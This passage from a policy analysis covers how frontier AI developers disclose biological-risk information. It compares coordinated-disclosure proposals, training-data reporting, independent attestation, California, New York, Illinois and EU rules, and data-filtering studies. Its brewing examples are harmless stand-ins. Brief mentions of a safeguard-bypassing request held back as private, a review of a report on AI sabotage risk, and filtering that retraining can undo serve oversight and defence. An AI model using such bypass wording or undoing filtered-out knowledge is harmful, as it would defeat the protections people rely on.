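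O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, propose an early-warning system centred on the US government. They developed it through interviews with 66 experts and borrowed the basic idea from cybersecurity, where people who find a flaw tell those who can fix it before they tell the public. Developers, evaluators and independent researchers would report dangerous capabilities to one coordinating office, which would pass the serious reports to "defenders", the agencies and companies able to respond. For a biological capability, these might include health agencies and companies that make DNA to order, which could improve their screening of customers' orders.

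O'Brien and colleagues estimate that the office would need 15 staff and about $8 million a year to handle 100 to 1,000 reports. To succeed, it would have to work quickly and secretly, because defenders have less time once potential attackers know that a capability exists. The proposal is therefore more useful for responding to a new danger than for showing the public whether a developer's safety claims are sound.

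### The dispute over training data

Nobody in this debate wants developers to publish their biology datasets, but there is disagreement about whether governments should receive details of them. Kolt and colleagues want governments to have a list of all biology-related training data. The Forum would keep private the specific data that made a model better at a biological benchmark, though its private tier can include government agencies "when appropriate". O'Brien and colleagues drew partly on Kolt and colleagues' proposal when listing what a report should contain, but they would leave out training datasets altogether, along with model architecture and the techniques for training and fine-tuning.

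Oversight is the best reason to tell governments what data a model was trained on. An official with a list of the data can check a developer's claim that it left out virology, for example, or ask whether a high score reflects skill or memorised test answers. Capability tests show more directly what a model can do, which weakens the case for sharing the list with an early-warning system, since such a system exists to respond to abilities that someone has already found. The list is more useful for general oversight, because tests can miss an ability. An official who knew that a model had learned from a specialised collection of laboratory records would know where to test more thoroughly.

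Trade secrecy is a good reason to limit who receives a description of the datasets, but a weaker reason to keep it from governments. O'Brien and colleagues object that the datasets are commercially sensitive. Choosing and preparing data is expensive, and a rival could copy the choices. Governments don't compete with developers, though, and Kolt and colleagues point out that aviation and financial regulators already have privileged access to new products. O'Brien and colleagues themselves want US freedom-of-information law to exempt any trade secrets in the reports. If that exemption is strong enough to protect commercially sensitive test results, it should also protect a description of the data.

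Theft is a more serious problem, since a legal exemption does not stop a hacker. O'Brien and colleagues expect most early reports to come from five to ten leading companies, so the coordinating office would be an attractive target for anyone trying to build a competing system. This is a strong argument against giving the office copies of datasets or exact training recipes, but a weaker one against giving it a summary. A thief with a summary would learn what kinds of data to look for, but would still have to obtain and prepare the data and train a model.

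The information hazard also grows with the level of detail. An attacker could use a list of the sources that most improved a model's performance on dangerous tasks to decide what to read, and the list could also help someone train another model. A statement that the developer excluded virology papers reveals very little, and the Forum accepts that developers may wish to publish such statements.

All three objections apply most strongly to itemised lists and least to broad descriptions. A sensible compromise would be to publish the main exclusions, give governments a description by category, and let officials inspect the itemised list at the company without taking a copy. This would preserve most of the benefit for oversight without creating a central store of valuable data. It would work only if the officials had the expertise to understand the list.

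### Making up for withheld detail

An attestation is a statement in which an independent party confirms that it has seen withheld details and says what it concluded from them. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts in developing *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks. Under this standard, a developer can omit sensitive information without losing marks if it shows the information to an independent party, such as a government AI safety institute, and includes that party's attestation in the model report.

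McCaslin and colleagues also show how to redact a document while keeping it useful. Their invented sample question omits the pathogen's name and the laboratory steps, but gives the approximate length of the missing passages and the question's difficulty relative to the rest of the test. Readers can then see how demanding the test is without learning how to do the task.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has provided examples of attestation outside biology. METR (2025) compared redacted and unredacted drafts of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by AI models, and judged the redactions "justified on balance". For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR worked with four companies and stated that, except where noted, there was "no additional redacted information that was important to our conclusions". METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated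 R&D" section* lists the evidence the reviewers considered, including five passages missing from the public version and answers to more than two dozen questions. The reviewers also tried to mark where their conclusions depended on non-public evidence. This detail is much more useful than a bare statement that an expert has read the full report, because readers can see what the reviewer had a chance to find.

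This practice is less established for biology. *Review of the CB risk determination* critiques Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological risks from Claude Mythos 5.1. It notes that the company had disclosed no independent assessment of the non-public evidence. It recommends that a third party examine all the data behind such decisions, and cites SecureBio's work on an earlier Anthropic risk report as a model.

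Even when the reviewer is careful, attestation requires readers to trust the judgement of one organisation, which may depend on the developer for access or money. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) notes that several developers already share many details with bodies such as national AI safety institutes, but argues that fuller public reports would let a wider range of experts suggest improvements. Attestation is therefore a good substitute for publishing hazardous details, but not for publishing ordinary facts such as the number of test questions.

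Anonymising reports addresses developers' fear of embarrassment. Kolt and colleagues would remove the developer's name from some reports before other companies and experts see them, but let governments with adequate security see the name. They acknowledge that readers may recognise a company from its tests. In a group as small as the Forum's, readers would often find it easy to guess the company.

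Companies fear lawsuits and penalties, so a reporting scheme needs legal safe harbours that protect them from liability for taking part. Kolt and colleagues suggest copying those in environmental and financial regulation. The Frontier Model Forum adds that voluntary sharing should not automatically trigger a formal duty to report, because companies would then share less. The industry has an interest in such protection. A well-designed safe harbour would protect a company from liability for reporting that a safeguard failed, but not for negligently letting it fail.

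### Six items from an imaginary report

Suppose a developer tests whether its model helps beginners work out why a batch of beer has stopped fermenting. The subject is harmless, but for practice the developer handles the information as if it were dangerous.

| Item | Tier | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sixty students took part, none of whom had brewed before | Public | Readers need to know whom the result applies to, and the information does not help anyone misuse the model |
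| With the model, 18 of 30 students found the fault; with internet search alone, 12 of 30 did | Public | This is the headline finding, and the comparison shows the uplift |
| A full scenario listing the beginner's equipment, each stage of the work and where the model might help | Restricted | Specialists need it to check the test, but for a dangerous task it could serve as a plan; the public version can be one sentence |
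| Engineers spent 200 hours improving the prompts and tools, with the exact settings attached | Public for the hours, restricted for the settings | The hours show how hard the developer tried, while the settings could help others get more out of the model |
| The exact wording of a request that gets around the model's safeguards | Private | Anyone could use it until the developer fixes the problem; a short public account can follow the repair |
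| The titles of 900 private brewery logbooks used to tune the model | Private | The list shows which sources improved the model and has commercial value; the public version can say "brewery records" |

The proposals differ most on the logbooks. Kolt and colleagues would send the list to the government, while O'Brien and colleagues would leave it out of the report.

The developer could also restrict who sees the headline finding. If 29 of the 30 students with the model had found the fault, and the task had been dangerous, the developer might publish only the risk level and give the figures to a trusted reviewer. In a statement, the reviewer could then confirm that the uplift was large, name the baseline and say whether the evidence supported the published risk level.

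## What the law requires developers to disclose

The Frontier Model Forum's tiers are voluntary, but the law now requires some disclosure. As of December 2026, two laws bind the developers of the most capable models: California's SB 53, in force since January, and the European Union's AI Act, whose duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. All four cover biological weapons within a broader category of catastrophic or "systemic" risk. None specifically requires developers to itemise their biology training data or to report misuse attempts that caused no harm.

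### The revoked federal order

An earlier US rule did single out biology. In October 2023, President Biden issued an executive order that required developers to tell the federal government about a model's training, who held its weights (the numbers it learns in training) and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. According to Kolt and colleagues, the order initially covered general models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and models trained mainly on genetic sequences with more than 10^23, a thousandth of that. The higher threshold alone would have missed most biological AI models, which typically need far less computing power.

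The order did not specify exactly what the reports had to contain, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. None of the three state laws has a lower threshold for biological models.

### Whom the state laws cover

California's law, reproduced in the online archive AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to "frontier models" trained with more than 10^26 operations. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would need nearly four months to do that many. Anyone who has trained such a model, or begun to, is a frontier developer. A frontier developer whose revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year is a large frontier developer and has more duties. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*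 (SB 315) use the same thresholds.

A frontier model must also be a foundation model, meaning one that is trained on broad data, produces general output and can be adapted to many different tasks. A model that only predicts protein structures would probably not qualify, however much computing power it used. Nearly all existing specialised biological tools are therefore likely to fall outside the state laws.

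When a general model is tuned for biology, the computing power used for tuning counts towards the threshold of 10^26 operations. A large developer also has to report on any "substantially modified" version of a frontier model that it releases, but it defines in its own framework which modifications are substantial.

### The legal version of a non-AI baseline

The state laws cover biological weapons through their definition of catastrophic risk. They define it as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. Qualifying incidents include a model "providing expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a biological weapon.

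The law's threshold of 50 is far below the thousands of casualties in OpenAI's definition of severe harm, so a company that assessed only the harms in its own policy could overlook some that the law covers. But the law covers an attack on crops or livestock only if the damage exceeds $1 billion. Its definition refers to weapons, so it also appears to exclude an accidental release from legitimate research, which Pannu and colleagues wanted developers to consider.

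All three laws also exclude information that the public can already get, in much the same form, from a source other than a foundation model. This non-AI baseline is stricter than some companies' reasoning about marginal risk, because a developer cannot discount a dangerous answer by pointing out that a rival's chatbot also gives it.

The exclusion for public information is hard to apply to uplift because it depends on whether information is already public, while uplift concerns what people can do. Suppose a model explains how yeast turns sugar into alcohol, and then works out from a brewer's own notes why one batch has stalled. The exclusion would cover the explanation, which is in textbooks, but not the diagnosis, which no public source contains. A long plan assembled from scattered public papers is harder to classify, since each fact is public but the combination may not be.

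The legislatures did not settle that question, define "expert-level" or choose a year for the comparison. They also did not require a trial with a comparison group, so a developer can comply without measuring uplift.

### What developers must publish

Every frontier developer in California must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. A smaller company's report need only give its website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. None of these items covers what the model can do in biology.

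A large developer must also publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, how far outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework. It may put these in a system card, so a company that already publishes a detailed card may have to change little. The New York and Illinois requirements are nearly identical, except that Illinois requires the summaries to be in a machine-readable format.

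The framework is a separate document in which a large developer explains how it sets capability thresholds, assesses and reduces risks, uses outside evaluators and manages the models it keeps for internal use. New York requires developers to explain these "in detail". The developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

A large developer can be liable for breaking its own framework, which makes the voluntary promises in it enforceable. If a framework commits the company to a trial with novices before each release, skipping the trial is a violation, but there is much less to enforce if it mentions only "appropriate testing". A cautious legal department therefore has a reason to keep the promises vague.

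Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. These summaries are confidential, but they give officials some information about unreleased models. California also protects employees who work on critical safety risks if they report a substantial danger or a violation of the law to the attorney general. Such an employee might report, for example, that a published summary misrepresented the results of a biological test. A materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk is a violation unless the developer made it reasonably and in good faith.

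SB 53 does not require developers to disclose anything about training data. The legislative digest in the California Legislature's *SB 53* notes that a separate California law requires developers to post documentation about the data used to train their generative AI systems. That law requires a general summary of the datasets and has no category for biology.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that "mere transparency is insufficient" and notes that several companies have already said their models could pose a greater risk of enabling biological threats. SB 53 allows a company to release such a model if it publishes the required documents and follows its own framework. SB 53 also requires only summaries, which is a more immediate weakness for readers who want to judge a biological claim. A paragraph saying that experts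 found no significant uplift might satisfy the law, even without stating the number of participants or what the comparison group used.

### Redactions, incidents and penalties

In all three states, a developer may redact a published document where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe the kind of information removed and the reason, as far as secrecy permits, and keep the full version for five years. These rules resemble the voluntary disclosure tiers, but California and New York do not require an independent party to confirm that a redaction was justified.

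The rules on incidents cover very little biological misuse. A "critical safety incident" includes harm from a catastrophic risk that has occurred, and theft of model weights that leads to death or injury. A user who seeks help with a weapon and fails has caused neither kind of incident. The suspected biological cases that Anthropic disclosed in September therefore appear to fall outside the duty to report. Kolt and colleagues, by contrast, would have developers report near misses and violations of usage policies.

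| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after determining, or having reason to believe, that it occurred | 72 hours after having reason to believe that it occurred |
| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
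| Who receives the incident report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and the attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| First annual public report on incidents | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |

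Incident reports are exempt from public-records requests in all three states. The annual reports will give only anonymised totals, and they may contain nothing about biology for years because the definition is so narrow.

These penalties apply only to large frontier developers, and only the state attorney general can seek them. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million penalty is 0.2% of that revenue, so the damage to its reputation may matter more. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that New York's attorney general announced a dedicated enforcement unit in November and that registration for large developers has opened. To register, developers provide ownership and contact details, but no information about their models.

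New York's new office may also consider adding reporting requirements by regulation. It could use that power to ask for more detail on biological tests without waiting for the legislature to pass another law.

### The Illinois audits

Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a law firm's summary, identifies annual independent audits as the main difference between Illinois and the other two states. Illinois requires a large frontier developer to hire a third party every year to check its compliance, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and payment cannot depend on the result.

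The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including the unredacted versions of published documents. To protect secrets, the company may require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no copies. The auditor's report must describe any material departures from the law, assess the company's internal controls and explain the methods used. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

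This partly provides the independent attestation that biological reporting has mostly lacked. An auditor who has read a hidden passage can tell whether the published summary misrepresents it. But the Illinois General Assembly asked for an audit of compliance, not a new scientific judgement. An auditor could confirm that a company ran every test it promised in its framework without assessing whether those tests measure uplift well. Illinois requires expertise in frontier model safety but does not mention biology.

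### The European Union

The European rules start at a lower amount of training computation. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*, another law firm's summary, the EU treats a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or produce images or video from text. Above 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, the law presumes that the model poses systemic risk. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk. The European rules probably don't cover a model that produces only DNA or protein sequences, even though 10^23 was also the biological threshold in the revoked US order.

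*Article 55* of the EU AI Act, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate those models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. It does not mention biology. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), drafted by independent experts, describes these duties in more detail. Developers may sign the code or show compliance with the Act in another way.

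Signatories must assess the risk that a model will enable chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents, including whether it would significantly lower the barriers for malicious actors or increase the harm they could do. The code lists human trials among the possible methods for assessing this uplift, but it does not prescribe a non-AI baseline. The code is broader than the state laws because it includes accidents.

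The main document is the safety and security model report. A signatory sends it, normally before release, to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report describes the model, its training method and its data at a high level. It also covers the evaluations and their results, the safeguards, the findings of external evaluators and the developer's reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable. The developer publishes a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and can remove sensitive material from it. Regulators therefore learn more than they would from an American transparency report, but the public may learn less.

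CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the code's safety chapter "goes far beyond current industry practices". It noted that developers must carry out the assessment before a model's first release and again before a significant update. The repeat assessment matters in biology because a new laboratory tool or further tuning could change what a model can do.

The deadline for reporting an incident depends on the harm. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists deadlines of two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and 15 days for serious harm to a person's health. The code allows 10 days for a death. Harm to one person is enough to require a report, whereas the state laws' definition of catastrophic risk sets a threshold of more than 50 casualties. But a blocked request for help with a weapon would not qualify, because no harm followed.

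Providers of all general-purpose models, including models without systemic risk, must prepare technical documentation and publish a summary of the training content, as the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* explains. The Commission's template for the summary sorts data by origin, such as public datasets, private datasets, scraped websites, user data and synthetic data, and has no heading for biology. If a developer trained a model on a private collection of virology protocols, the summary might show only that the developer used private data.

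The Commission may be able to find out more. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to request information, obtain access to models and order recalls, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. The power to request information matters most for biology, because the Commission could ask about particular datasets or biological tuning when investigating whether a developer has properly assessed its risks. Developers' answers would not automatically become public.

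### Room for a federal rule

All three states have planned for a federal rule on incident reporting. California and New York may each designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document with reporting requirements substantially equivalent to or stricter than their own, and a developer can then follow that instead. Illinois added the condition that the federal rule must also require independent audits. California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

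In California and New York, the substitution covers only incident reports, so a large developer would still have to publish summaries of its risk assessments. None of the conditions concerns biology, so a federal rule could replace the state deadlines without requiring more detail about biological tests.

### Where the gaps are

The laws require developers to disclose the most about evaluations and the least about how they prepared their models for biological work. The table shows what each law requires for each of the four kinds of disclosure. The New York and Illinois rules take effect in January 2027 unless the table gives a later date.

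| Disclosure | California | New York | Illinois | European Union | Required by none of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | General public documentation, under a separate law | No specific duty | No specific duty | Public summary by type of source; further details to the regulator | A list or breakdown of biology data |
| Optimisation | No specific duty | No specific duty | No specific duty | General account of training methods, to the regulator | An account of tuning or software tools for biology |
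| Evaluations | Public summary of catastrophic-risk assessments and results | Same as California | Same as California, with compliance audits from 2028 | Detailed report to the regulator under the code; public summary where necessary | A comparison with a specified non-AI baseline |
| Misuse records | Confidential reports of critical safety incidents | Same as California, with a shorter deadline | Same as California, with a shorter deadline | Reports of serious incidents to the regulator | Records of blocked attempts and other violations of usage policies |

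## Describing biology training data and optimisation for biological tasks

A model learns most of what it knows in pretraining, the first stage of training, which uses enormous quantities of text or other data. Developers then tune it on smaller sets of chosen examples, and some connect it to scientific software. These steps can all change how much help a model gives beyond what textbooks and search engines offer. No law in force requires developers to itemise the biological data, tuning and tools they use, so readers mostly depend on what each company chooses to disclose.

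### What an informative description contains

Describing training data by category gives readers enough to judge most claims, and it reveals much less than listing the titles of individual papers. The table does this for an imaginary model that answers questions about brewing.

| Item | What the developer states | Brewing example |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of source | Broad categories, and whether the material is public, licensed or made by the developer | Public web pages, textbooks, licensed brewery records |
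| Amounts | The share of training data in each category, and how often the model saw it | Brewery records were 1% of the text, and the model saw each one four times |
| Inclusion and exclusion | Subjects added or left out on purpose, with the reason | Added fermentation science; left out customers' private recipes |
| Decision-makers | The roles and expertise of those who drew the line | Two brewers proposed the rule, and the head of safety approved it |
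| Checks on the filter | How often it made mistakes, and what the trained model still knew | Brewers read 500 removed pages and found 40 that should have stayed |
| Useful ability lost | Scores on harmless subjects close to the excluded one | Answers about bread yeast became slightly worse |

Amounts of training data are easy to misread because developers often repeat valuable data. If biology papers make up 2% of a collection, and a model is trained on each of them three times and on everything else once, the papers account for 6 parts in 104 of the training, or about 5.8%. A report that gave only the 2% figure would understate their weight by almost two thirds.

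Each of the last two rows of the table can mislead without the other. A developer could remove every page that mentions a cell from the training data and report that its model scored very low on a test of hazardous knowledge, but the model would be useless to a medical student. A developer that removed almost nothing could truthfully report no loss of useful ability while leaving the hazardous knowledge in place.

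### A complete list or a single sentence

The complete list of biology training data that Kolt and colleagues want governments to receive would be very long. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) searched a small research model's training data for documents with at least two terms from a list associated with biological threats. (They are not the O'Brien and colleagues who proposed the early-warning system.) The collection held more than 400 million documents, according to a summary, also titled *Deep Ignorance*, by EleutherAI, the research group that co-led the study. About 8.4% of the main pretraining documents met the two-term threshold, which suggests over 30 million in the whole collection. A list covering every field of the life sciences would probably be longer. No official could read it, so a government would also need the data sorted by source and subject.

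Developers publish far less than this. In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, two models whose weights anyone can download. It described the training data as trillions of tokens (word fragments) of text, with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge. It said it had filtered out harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", by reusing filters built for GPT-4o, a model released more than a year earlier. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), OpenAI's paper on the dangers of the same models, adds that the company roughly halved several biology-related datasets. This is hard to interpret without knowing their sizes, since half of a very large dataset may still teach a model a great deal.

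Anthropic gives a more general description in its June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, stating that it used several cleaning and filtering methods, "including deduplication and classification". Deduplication removes repeated copies, and classification sorts documents automatically. Readers cannot tell from this description whether any of the filtering targeted biological content.

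O'Brien, Casper and colleagues reviewed public statements about filtering that several leading developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had made by mid-2025. They found that none gave precise details of what it had removed, how, how much, or how it had judged the result. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, one of the team, told Fortune (2025) that the companies are "incredibly secretive" and withhold details for competitive reasons and because of copyright risks.

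Such concerns explain why a company would not name its sources. But a rival or a copyright lawyer could do little with the share of documents that a safety filter removed, and even less with the filter's error rate.

Publishing details of filtered data can create an information hazard. As a precaution, *Deep Ignorance* withheld the documents it had filtered out, but it published its models, its code and the percentages of documents removed. EleutherAI explains that the project could be fairly open because it used a harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge. A company that filters actual hazardous knowledge would have to withhold more, such as its list of search terms, but it could still publish the percentages.

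### Two filtering studies that give numbers

The *Deep Ignorance* study is close to an exemplary disclosure. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, trained several models from scratch. The models had the same design, with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and each processed 550 billion tokens in training. They differed mainly in how their training data was filtered.

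The filter had up to two stages. The first checked every document against the list of terms, and about nine in ten passed without further review. The stricter version removed all the rest, which made up 8.42% of documents in the main part of pretraining and 9.36% in a final part that used more specialised material. In the milder version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the final part and removed only 4.96% of all documents in that part. It cleared almost half of what the word list had flagged, which gives some idea of how much ordinary science such a list catches.

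The filtering classifier used an estimated 0.83% of the computation that went into training, and the whole run took about a day and a half on 80 chips. A large developer could hardly cite expense as a reason for not filtering.

To check the result, the team used a public multiple-choice test of facts related to biological risk but harmless in themselves. Anyone who always chose the longest of the four answers would score 46%, against 25% for random guessing, so the team dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. It also used a second format, in which the model never saw the options side by side. In that format the filtered models did no better than chance, and the team saw no loss of unrelated knowledge.

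The models were small, handled only text and were weaker than other open models of similar size, so the percentages may not apply to a frontier model. The team had deliberately removed too much rather than too little, and warned that this might affect the models in ways that standard tests miss.

Anthropic published its own experiment in the same month. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used a classifier to score each document for harmful chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear content, and removed those above a threshold. They then trained pairs of models, one on the filtered data and one on the unfiltered. Accuracy on a test of hazardous knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, which the researchers describe as a 33% reduction.

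The larger figure allows for guessing, which would score 25% on questions with four options:

(30.8 − 25) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 ÷ 8.7 ≈ 0.67

The filtered model lost about one third of its advantage over chance, a drop of 2.9 percentage points. Both figures are correct, but someone who read only "33%" could easily imagine a larger drop. A report should give the raw scores and the score for guessing so that readers can calculate the reduction themselves. Chen and colleagues also combined the hazardous fields into one result, so it does not show how much the filter changed the model's knowledge of biology.

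The researchers found no significant loss in general knowledge, prose, code, or ordinary chemistry and biology after filtering the training data, although the mathematics results were noisy. The chemistry and biology results were the most informative, because a filter that removed too much would damage those abilities first.

The experiment also shows why a developer should test the trained model as well as the filter. Chen and colleagues compared classifiers by their F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flagged documents that really are harmful) with recall (the share of harmful documents that the classifier flags):

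F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

On the F1 score, where a perfect classifier scores 1, a large model with written instructions scored 0.96 and a much smaller, specially trained one scored 0.94. Yet when the researchers added the large model as a second step after the small one, the filter no longer worked, and the model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the hazardous questions than with no filter. They suspect that the test documents, which an AI model had written, differed too much from real ones. Reporting only the F1 score of 0.96 would have made the worse filter look like the better one.

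Chen and colleagues did not say whether any released version of Claude had gone through the same filter. Research by a company's staff is evidence of the methods the company could use, but readers need a statement about a particular model to know whether the company used them on it.

Developers may also need to change the unit in which they report data filtering. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi, 2026) describes filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents. If developers adopt this approach, they will have to report the percentage of tokens filtered, because "we removed 5% of documents" will no longer describe what they did.

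### Exclusions in biological AI models

Developers of biological AI models can describe what they excluded from training data more exactly than developers of text models can, because biological databases usually label each sequence with the organism it came from. They can leave out a whole branch of life without using a classifier to estimate what each document is about.

The developers of ESM3, which generates proteins, and Evo 2, which works with DNA, both kept certain viral data out of training. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that ESM3 became noticeably worse at tasks involving viruses and that Evo 2 did poorly on predictions about viruses that infect people. The exclusions therefore worked as intended, but they also made the models less useful for medical research on viruses. Chan and colleagues note that during the COVID-19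 pandemic, scientists used protein models to predict how the virus would change and to speed up work on vaccines.

Published accounts of the Evo 2 exclusion differ. Chan and colleagues say it covers viruses known to infect humans, while Bloomfield and colleagues say it covers viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes animals, plants and fungi. The second description is much wider and would include, for example, a virus that infects only tomato plants. If specialists summarise the same decision in two ways, a general reader is unlikely to know what a phrase like "sensitive viral data" covers, so developers should state the boundary of an exclusion in biological terms.

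Chan and colleagues caution that the effect of excluding data may not last once someone retrains a model. A developer can still truthfully report that the released version learned from no data of a certain kind, but cannot infer that modified copies will never help anyone with that subject. This limit matters most for a model whose weights are public, because the developer cannot recall the copies. For such a model, the report should say whether anyone tested the exclusion after further training, and the details of the test belong in a restricted version.

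Some evidence suggests that removing data early is more durable than the alternatives. In the *Deep Ignorance* study, the gaps in the filtered models withstood over ten times as much further training as safeguards that developers add after pretraining, but the researchers described that amount of training as not very large in absolute terms.

### Sorting biological data by sensitivity

Each developer currently decides alone which biological data are too sensitive to use. Bloomfield and colleagues, some of whom also worked with Pannu on the list of high-consequence capabilities, want a shared classification. They cite more than 100 researchers who supported data controls at a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting, where biologists agreed on limits for early genetic engineering.

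Their proposal has five Biosecurity Data Levels, numbered 0 to 4. The researchers assign a type of data to a higher level if they expect training a model on it to contribute more to a dangerous capability. The vast majority of biological data, including the genome of brewer's yeast, would be at level 0 and stay open to everyone. The numbers resemble laboratory biosafety levels but are unrelated to them.

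| Level | Condition for access | Examples of controls |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Optional monitoring |
| 1 | Managed access | Records of who used the data, alerts for unusual activity, limits on bulk downloads |
| 2 | Accredited identity | The level 1 controls, with physical security keys and hidden marks for tracing leaked copies |
| 3 | Approval of the particular use | The level 2 controls, with work inside a trusted research environment |
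| 4 | Screening in advance | The level 3 controls, with facial recognition and fuller records of where data came from |

A trusted research environment is a secure computer system that holds the data permanently. Researchers send their code to it, and only results that have passed a check can leave. Health researchers in England already analyse patient records this way. Such systems have not yet handled the largest AI training runs. They are also expensive, so Bloomfield and colleagues want public money to help small laboratories use them.

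The levels would apply only to newly created data about pathogens, since nobody can withdraw what is already public. An independent board would write the rules for scientists in companies as well as universities. Scientists would classify their own data before collecting them, a committee would review the decision by a fixed deadline, and anyone who disagreed could appeal. The restrictions would lift for a pathogen that was causing a serious outbreak, because fast sharing matters most then.

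The levels would also make reports shorter and clearer if governments adopted them. A developer could write "we used no data above level 1", and readers would know what that meant without seeing a list of hazardous datasets. The levels might make exclusions more durable too, because anyone who wanted to put the sensitive data back would have a harder time finding it.

The levels are still hypotheses. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that a model gains abilities closely related to the information in its data, but they acknowledge that some models predict the traits of viruses from simpler data than the framework implies they need. If models can generalise that well, the levels will need revision. Bloomfield and colleagues call for systematic tests of what happens when developers include or exclude particular datasets. Developers could supply some of this evidence by publishing scores for models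 trained with and without the excluded data.

The framework would also be of limited use for reporting on general language models. It assigns levels only to sequences, structures and laboratory measurements, but much of a chatbot's knowledge of biology comes from papers, textbooks and web pages.

### Tuning a model for biology

A developer that filters biology out of a model's pretraining data may add some back later. Kolt and colleagues want an account of tuning and intended users, and the obvious place to look for one is the versions of general models that companies now sell to life scientists.

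OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (April 2026) announced a model designed to support work in biology, drug discovery and translational medicine, which turns laboratory findings into treatments. OpenAI named Amgen and Moderna among the early customers. To get access, an organisation must do legitimate research that benefits the public, have proper safety oversight, and restrict the model to approved people in a secure environment.

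Access was at first limited to qualified companies in the United States. In May, OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* extended it to vetted developers and US government partners, and in September the company opened it to eligible organisations worldwide. A report that describes intended users should therefore include a date, because the group was much smaller in April than in September.

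OpenAI gives more detail about tuning for its GPT-Rosalind series than for its general models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (June 2026), the company further trained GPT-5.5 on data "related to beneficial life sciences capability". It also trained the model not to refuse sophisticated biology questions, although the model still refuses malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone make a weapon. OpenAI relies mainly on vetting customers, and does not use the automatic monitors that block unsafe answers in real time on its more widely available models.

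That is a clear account of how the safeguards changed, but the account of the data is much less detailed. The section on data and training is two sentences long and covers the subject matter in a single phrase. It omits the amounts of data, the kinds of sources, and the names or roles of the people who chose the material.

Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI states that GPT-Rosalind-5.5 "was not specifically trained on virology or biothreat creation". The word "specifically" limits the claim, because even if the extra training contained no virology, the model started from GPT-5.5 and kept whatever GPT-5.5 had learned. The test results are consistent with the claim but don't prove it. The tuned model matched or beat GPT-5.5 on every biological misuse test except one, on virology troubleshooting.

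The comparison with GPT-5.5, the starting model, is valuable because it isolates the effect of tuning on biology data. On a private test about real laboratory work, for example, the score rose from 55.8% to 63.2%. The comparison does not replace a non-AI baseline.

In autumn 2025, Anthropic introduced Claude for Life Sciences, a set of scientific connections, instructions and support for its general models. It reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.83 on a test of laboratory protocols, compared with 0.74 for the previous Sonnet and 0.79 for people. Readers cannot tell from the scores alone whether Anthropic had added biology data or simply built a better model.

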